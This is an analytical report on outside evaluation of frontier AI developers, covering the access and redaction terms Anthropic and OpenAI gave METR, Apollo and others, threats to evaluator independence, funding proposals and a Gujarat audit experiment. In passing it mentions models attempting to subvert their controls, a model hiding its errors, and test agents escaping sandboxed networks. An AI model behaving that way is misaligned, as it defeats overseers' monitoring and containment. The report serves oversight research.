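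Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Accounts differ on whether the exclusions limit what METR can see or what it can publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR cannot see. UA.News lists the same three as things Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. The difference matters most for architecture, because access to it would let METR consider it when judging a risk, even if METR could not describe it publicly.

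Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less than employee-like access but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has published a pilot review of the previous report.

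Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Starting with limited terms is sensible when neither side knows how the other handles confidential information. But it also means Anthropic will decide whether to expand those terms just after reading what SecureBio wrote about the company. A favourable review on these terms is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because the public cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsh one.

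### What redaction did to METR's November report

The first major METR report after the October announcement came from an arrangement that predated it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it also saw data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data.

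According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but much of the basis for that estimate is missing from the report.

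The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The table showed readers where the argument had gaps, but they could not judge the missing evidence themselves. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

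Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, making the risks worse. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against sharing them confidentially with a regulator or a second evaluator, who could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

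The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under the same redaction right. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Anthropic did not redact this. It was a fairly mild test of METR's freedom, however, since the two agreed about the level of risk and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions about the speed-up matched his own.

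McCandlish also said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluation that Amodei had promised. The November reports are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction right it announced in October. That right should leave the company less room to remove evidence, but the categories it can redact may still cover much of what METR most wants to explain. A report on an incident or a safety practice that embarrasses Anthropic would be a better test of how it uses the right than another estimate of research speed.

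### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the AI evaluator Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, model checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies promised independent assessments. thezvi notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

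METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment in post-training, the later stages of training.

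Goodfire's work on model internals is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, though Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses. thezvi likens this to contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on OpenAI than an assessment written for them would.

The table sets these agreements beside Anthropic's arrangements. A dash marks a term that is unconfirmed.

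| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Duration | Staff contact | Funding | Redaction | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Began by 15 October; end date — | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR takes no pay | Narrow categories; no veto over findings | Yes, and it can dispute them |
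| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of the August risk report | One review | — | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | — | — | Anthropic pays | Limited publication rights; details unsettled in October | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Staff approved by OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; fee — | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
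| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one training run; monitoring, provisionally | — | — | METR takes no pay | Confidential information | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | — | — | — | Confidential information | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | — | — | — | Confidential information | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice |

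The entries on METR's pay come from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens. METR's two rows give the clearest comparison between the developers because the evaluator is the same. METR can examine Anthropic's conduct generally, whereas at OpenAI it has considerable freedom but only within a single training run. A failure in another run would fall outside the first assessment, however serious.

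Both companies now generally let evaluators say when a significant redaction has occurred, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot. The main exception is Anthropic's lowest tier, where Anthropic must approve a report and can therefore prevent its publication.

### Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI

Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will test the four claims Apollo proposed earlier to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

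For the first stage, OpenAI provides selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how it intervened in training. Apollo can also see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI has the right to withhold material but has agreed not to do so merely because something might look bad.

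These limits affect what Apollo can conclude. Apollo claims, among other things, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If it sees the records of two models over three months, it can establish at most that those two models made no recorded attempt in that time. A third model, or the same two a month earlier, might have attempted it. A regulator who reads that "no subversion was found" would need to know which models and which period Apollo examined.

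Apollo will publish two reports. One will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal deployment and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will describe methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo calls its freedom to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

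OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The rule against hiding unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce, because the evidence for them will often include details of how OpenAI trains its models, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether an objection about trade secrets is honest.

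Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved employee mentions that the training team changed a reward after a model began hiding its errors. Apollo might find independent evidence of the change in OpenAI's records of training interventions. If the change isn't in the records, Apollo can ask OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the employee's account as a finding.

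There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember, or know only part of a story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. The rule also protects staff from finding their casual comments in a public report. But OpenAI has some control over both ways of confirming a remark, because it decides whether to attest and can sometimes withhold the records that would make an attestation unnecessary. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it also reveals what it has heard, and if only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to guess who mentioned it.

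OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. According to Boise State Public Radio, if other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee would therefore have to raise any concern about the company with the company's knowledge. This is likely to deprive Apollo of some of the information it most needs, because employees with serious complaints will mind the rule much more than those with routine things to say.

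### The dismissals and the argument over the pledge

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors "really get employee-level access", rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon.

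Korbak's view of the programme has some weight because he knew from the inside how OpenAI dealt with evaluators. But he had just lost his job there, and neither his statement nor his colleagues' concerns show the reason for the dismissals. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could affect evaluators' work, because evaluators need frank information from employees who know the systems, and those employees may now be more careful about what they say.

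Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale based her criticism on the terms, telling Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other about their work. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues and had no Slack.

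OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could get statements from the company about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

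The critics have the better case on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Access to selected models and pre-approved colleagues is much less than an employee has, and Anthropic gave METR something closer to employee access despite the lack of industry standards. Ahmad's answer is stronger on whether the access is enough for the work, since METR may learn a great deal about one training run without reading Slack. But the messages in which staff discuss problems are among the best evidence for claims about how OpenAI behaves as a company.

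thezvi welcomes the agreements as credible work that no one had forced OpenAI to permit, and hopes that the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman described. Apollo, too, called it an ambitious first step towards broader rights when it was announced. It seems to have become less satisfied since. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce reportedly also said that its access fell short of an employee's. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so these reports need confirmation from the evaluators themselves. If they are accurate, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion on some of its four claims, and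 its right to explain why will matter more than its right to publish the results.

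## When is an evaluator independent and competent?

A contract can let an evaluator publish an unfavourable finding, but the evaluator must be willing to publish it and skilled enough to get it right. An evaluator is more independent of a developer the less it stands to gain or lose from its conclusions, and more competent the more often those conclusions are correct, given the access it has. Almost every evaluator of frontier models has some tie to the companies it examines, so a regulator needs to know what those ties are and which findings they could distort.

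### Five threats to independence

Payment by the developer is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator may go easy on a client to win the next contract. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and has defended this as temporary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

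An evaluator may also have other business with the developer, or own shares in it. When Anthropic (2025) formed a joint business group with Accenture, it said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it could move worried clients to another developer's models. It would still lose from a finding that put them off AI altogether. Shares create a similar conflict for individuals. Koivula and Tlaie (2025),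 in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors who used to work at AI companies may hold shares that they cannot sell for some time.

Evaluators who take no money from a developer still depend on it for future access. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen only when a company agrees to or commissions them. This dependence can be harder to escape than dependence on money, because a non-profit can look for another donor but only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude model. METR and Redwood Research disclosed that fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced their report on OpenAI.

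Evaluators and developers also know each other socially and move between the same employers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Such ties can affect a report even when everyone is honest, because people are slower to suspect a friend of carelessness and find it more unpleasant to accuse one. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company later also has a financial motive to report favourably.

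The threat to independence that is hardest to detect is a belief, shared by evaluators and developers, about which risks matter. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that many evaluators and developers' employees belong to the same professional networks and hold similar views on AI risk. They warn of an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues see its influence in the attention that evaluators and lawmakers give to catastrophes. For example, a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An evaluation designed around that threshold would not help a school find out whether an AI tutor misleads its pupils.

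The beliefs that evaluators share with developers affect what evaluators look for more than how leniently they judge what they find. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people has little reason to play down evidence that it might. Evaluators and developers may also agree because the evidence supports their view. Kalkar and colleagues have their own interest in the matter, since two of them work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI and would gain from a wider remit. They allow evaluators to have opinions but ask them not to let those opinions decide the findings in advance.

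### The dispute over METR

In his September essay, Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to government supervisors sometimes working inside banks. Four days later, SE Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

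SE Gyges's argument that METR and Anthropic are close starts from METR's own disclosure of social ties. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. The disclosure only partly supports this, because METR confirms strong ties but doesn't say whether they involve the people who examine Anthropic or Anthropic's own staff. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would answer that question at little cost.

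The financial argument is weaker. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although it accepts free tokens, which SE Gyges values at many millions of dollars. METR cannot spend tokens on salaries, but if a developer stopped supplying them, it would have to raise money or do less work. It therefore depends on developers even if nobody profits from the tokens.

SE Gyges also traces METR's donations. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR but admits having no proof. Even if it didn't, people with a stake in Anthropic are an important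 source of money for the field, and evaluators know it. This puts much less direct pressure on evaluators than a contract with Anthropic would, because Anthropic cannot stop the grant.

SE Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. By October METR had six people inside Anthropic, about a sixth of its staff. Its study of Anthropic's research speed took roughly half a year of one person's work, enough to investigate one question but far too little to watch everything Anthropic does. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring system showed that a small team can still find serious faults.

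SE Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It cannot order the company to change anything, and no law stops the company from ending the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

In its published work, METR has reported faults in developers' monitoring and disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is evidence against the claim that it is subservient. A finding that Anthropic had broken a safety promise would test METR's independence more, because it would embarrass people METR's staff know and METR could lose its access.

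METR is therefore a check because it can discover problems and make them public, and SE Gyges underrates that ability. It cannot do what a bank supervisor does, so Amodei's comparison was misleading on that point. SE Gyges also accuses Amodei of bad faith, but the ties described in the essay do not establish that.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Evaluators had begun writing their own rules before the argument over embedding. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues. According to Dave and colleagues, its conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal (standing aside because of a conflict of interest). Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 on developers that limit evaluators' access to information or give them too little time for a confident assessment.

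Each condition addresses a different weakness. Access rules protect an evaluator from having to endorse claims it could not check. A ban on results-based payment stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report. Recusal takes a person with a conflict of interest off a particular job but lets the organisation continue the work, which is useful in a field with few experienced evaluators.

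Banning fees that depend on the findings still leaves much of the financial pressure on evaluators in place. Suppose an evaluator earns 3 million dollars a year from one developer and believes a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost it 600,000 dollars in expected income, even though the contract doesn't link its fee to the findings. The evaluator would avoid that cost only if someone other than the developer paid for the work, or if it had enough other clients.

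The open letter that researchers signed in September went further. Besides ruling out other significant business with frontier companies, it said that evaluators should not be owned or governed by them or accept rewards that depend on findings. From what is publicly known, METR meets the ownership condition, and it takes no fee that could depend on its findings. The free tokens it receives are harder to classify, because the letter does not ban support that doesn't depend on the findings. Neither the letter's minimum conditions nor the parts of AEF-1 that Dave and colleagues mention would stop evaluators and developers from sharing blind spots.

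SecureBio assesses every model under its own rules, which expand on AEF-1 and ban developers from using redactions to hide unfavourable findings. But Anthropic must approve SecureBio's reports on its models, so that ban can protect readers only if SecureBio is willing to abandon an assessment or say publicly that a developer has blocked one.

Developers have accepted some of these ideas in principle. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI wants evaluators and AI companies to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Disclosure is a good start because it lets readers discount a finding, but they often won't know by how much. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that ignores it.

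### Who should pay?

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator it has chosen. This provides money quickly but removes none of the five threats. Philanthropy, which supports METR, removes the developer's fee, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. The argument over Coefficient Giving also shows that donors can have interests of their own.

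Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or 10 to 50 million dollars by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. It would also rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

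The cost seems manageable. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages 200 million a year, several times what one company would owe under the formula. The voluntary contributions are a greater weakness, because a company could leave after a report it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding and assemble the founding members. The Forum belongs to the industry, so it should have no say in which assessors the fund chooses.

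Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay an evaluation fee on a sliding scale. A separately governed administrator would collect and distribute the money. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests and evidence they needed, and the administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing costs. Developers could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but could not pick a replacement.

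The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages. It would not pay extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults, because paying by the number of faults would tempt evaluators to exaggerate trivial ones. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This is the strongest funding proposal, but it requires a law and several institutions that do not exist. An administrator that relies on a small circle of experts could also keep choosing evaluators who share the same views.

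If evaluators were publicly funded, developers would not have to pay them. Britain funds AISI this way, though AISI still depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political changes, funding restrictions and pay limits can harm government bodies. Low pay makes it harder to hire people developers also want, and may encourage staff to think about a future job with a developer.

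| Funding design | Who chooses the evaluator? | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | None of the five threats | All five threats |
| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator and developer by agreement | Payment by the developer | Dependence on access, social ties, shared beliefs, donors' interests |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Direct payment by one developer | Companies can withdraw; access, social ties, shared beliefs |
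| Compulsory levy | An independent administrator | The developer's control over payment and choice | Social ties, shared beliefs; access unless the law also compels it |
| Public budget | The government | Payment by the developer | Access where it is voluntary, career ties, shared beliefs, political pressure |

No funding design alone addresses conflicts of interest from shares, outside business or friendships, so each would also need rules on them. The levy has the best chance of reducing evaluators' dependence on developers for future access, because Kalkar and colleagues combine it with an arbitrator who could order a developer to provide necessary evidence. The next section covers evidence from other industries on how much changing who pays improves inspection.

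### Competence and containment

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still be wrong. In the hypothetical network test, an honest evaluator that lacked the skill to ask for a different version of the model would have reported a false negative, and people would have been more likely to believe it because the evaluator was independent.

Kalkar and colleagues report a survey in which participants rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. They add that evaluators need to know the setting where a system is used, so someone assessing an AI classroom tutor needs to understand teaching. They would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work rather than for AI in general. They also recommend proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories take. For AI, an examiner might hide a known backdoor in several models and count how many an evaluator finds.

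The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, issued guidance in July on good methods for outside evaluators. UK AISI described it as the Network's first document on best practice and hoped it would make evaluations easier to compare. Guidance can improve a competent evaluator's work, but a regulator still needs another way to find out which evaluators have followed it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad complained that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas.

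Competence and independence can also conflict. People who have trained frontier models know where problems are likely to be, but they often own shares in the companies they would examine, or have friends or former colleagues there. Similarly, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience of putting AI into businesses as an advantage for the work, but that same line of business creates Accenture's conflict of interest. A mixed team would be better than a ban on former employees, because insiders could suggest where to look while people without those ties took responsibility for the conclusions.

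Evaluators must also keep their tests from harming anyone else. A test of hacking ability gives an AI agent tools and targets inside a closed network, and the evaluator has to make sure the agent cannot leave it. In 2026 some evaluators failed. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three escapes, about one in every 47,000 runs, but a rare failure can still do serious damage when developers run this many tests. The faulty scenario at the contractor Irregular also shows how one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers at once.

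The proposed security standards are mainly meant to protect developers' secrets, and they deal less fully with containing an agent during a test. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have strong internal security, and Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body check it. An evaluator could pass such a check and still connect a test network to the internet by accident. A licence to test hacking ability should therefore require the evaluator to show that it can contain an agent, and a government institute that runs such tests needs to meet the same standard as a contractor.

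These incidents gave people good reason to doubt some evaluators' competence, but there is little evidence of how far confidence fell. Kalkar and colleagues say that the year's breaches, which included failures by developers, prompted calls for better measurement and independent assessment. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 86 per cent of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI development. In a December 2025 report by Fathom, 67 per cent of respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, private bodies that governments would license to check AI systems. The polls used different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether trust in evaluators rose or fell. They do suggest that outside evaluation still had support after the incidents.

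### Two models of the incentives

If outsiders could tell good evaluators from bad ones, they could reward the good ones with their trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to examine how much this would help. In the model, users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Participants tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better. A "regulator" can be a private audit firm to which a government has delegated enforcement, so the results are also relevant to evaluators.

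In the basic version, a regulator's gain from enforcing the rules rather than neglecting them is

−c − x(1 − y)v,

where c is the cost of enforcement, x the share of users who trust the system, y the share of developers who are safe, and v the cost of punishing an unsafe one. The expression is always negative, so regulators do better by cutting corners, however severe the punishment for developers. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety. Users go on using the system if even unsafe AI benefits them, and abandon it if unsafe AI harms them.

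Alalawi and colleagues first try paying regulators a reward, r, for each unsafe developer they catch. The gain from enforcement becomes −c + x(1 − y)(r − v). In one set of simulations, c is 0.5 and r − v is 1.5. If users come to trust the system fully, x is 1, and regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once developers improve, regulators stop enforcing, unsafe developers return, and the cycle repeats. Paying evaluators for each fault they find would create the same problem, because they would earn least when their work had succeeded in reducing faults.

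The second solution is to let users withhold their trust from regulators with a bad reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding, b, only when people adopt AI, so a negligent regulator loses that funding. When all developers are safe and all users trust a good regulator, the regulator gains b − c by continuing to enforce, where c is the cost of enforcement. If b is 4 and c is 0.5, the gain is 3.5 and enforcement can last. If c rises to 5, the gain falls to −1 and conditional trust is not enough. The result supports public spending on evaluators' skills and equipment, which could lower the cost of finding unsafe systems.

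But the second solution assumes that everyone knows each regulator's reputation. Outsiders know much less about frontier AI evaluators, especially when developers redact the evidence needed to judge an evaluator's work. In the model, regulators that enforce the rules also never miss an unsafe developer. Developers cannot choose their regulator, pay it or deny it access, so the model leaves out three of the main pressures on evaluators. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that users cannot choose between AI systems and that the model does not fully capture the race between companies.

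Dave and colleagues built a more detailed simulation, with six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, four kinds of funder, a media organisation and 51 groups of consumers. In some runs language models make the decisions of the larger institutions. The developers compete on benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, and gradually learn which skills raise their scores. The simulation then compares each model's score with how well the model satisfies the consumers who need those skills.

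The experiment compares publishing the test questions and the weight given to each skill with keeping them private. Secrecy should make it harder for developers to train for the test. It narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private questions rewarded. An evaluator that protects its tests from developers can therefore produce misleading scores if it measures the wrong things, which is a failure of competence rather than independence.

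Dave and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for others to test, because they set the consumers' needs by hand and their definition of the gap partly determines the results. Their benchmarks measure general usefulness, whereas a regulator may need to know the most harm a model could do. Published scores in the simulation also never fall, so a later test cannot show that an earlier one was too generous. They suggest that such simulations could explore how evaluator independence affects the market, but their experiment varies only the secrecy of the tests and does not compare evaluators paid by developers with those who are not.

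## What happened in other industries where firms chose or hosted their inspectors?

The simulation by Dave and colleagues left open how much it matters who chooses and pays an evaluator. Economists have tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Evidence from company auditing, aircraft certification and bank supervision in the United States is weaker, because reforms there followed a scandal or a disaster and had no randomly chosen comparison group. But the firms in those industries are large and technically complex, so they have more in common with AI developers than a textile mill in Gujarat does.

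### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

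These safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings. The Board distrusted the reports and seldom acted on them. Manufacturers complained that this made the programme useless, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). In 2010 the High Court ruled that the programme must continue and that the Board must use the results.

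The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
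- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors had mostly reported figures just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance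 by about 80 per cent.

Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this result, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned to at random. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded more particle readings just below the limit than the repeat visits supported. The new rules also did not persuade more factories to take part, and about three in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system.

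About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted less than those under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the project, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

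The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made most of the reductions. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported them accurately.

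The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effect, because the treated factories received them as a package. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some might have failed alone. A factory that could still choose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if the fee were flat, and a randomly assigned auditor could still invent readings or take a bribe if nobody checked. There is some evidence that accuracy pay had its own effect, because reported pollution at the treated factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began at the start of the second year, after falling during the first. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

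The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the audited firm selects and pays, and he called the old system a straw man. His objection is a fair reason not to expect an 80 per cent improvement elsewhere, because auditors who are mostly honest have fewer false reports to correct. But Anthropic also selected and paid Accenture, as audited firms did under the old system.

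Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and repeat checks across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. Factories still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price. Under the levy that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI, developers would likewise pay without choosing the evaluator. However, Duflo and colleagues studied only two years and warned that the people who checked the auditors might eventually collude with them.

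AI evaluation could also copy the repeat checks. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 test results, five of them false, and a second team repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random. The second team has about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one test with a false result. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model available, because a later version might give different results even if the original ones were reported correctly.

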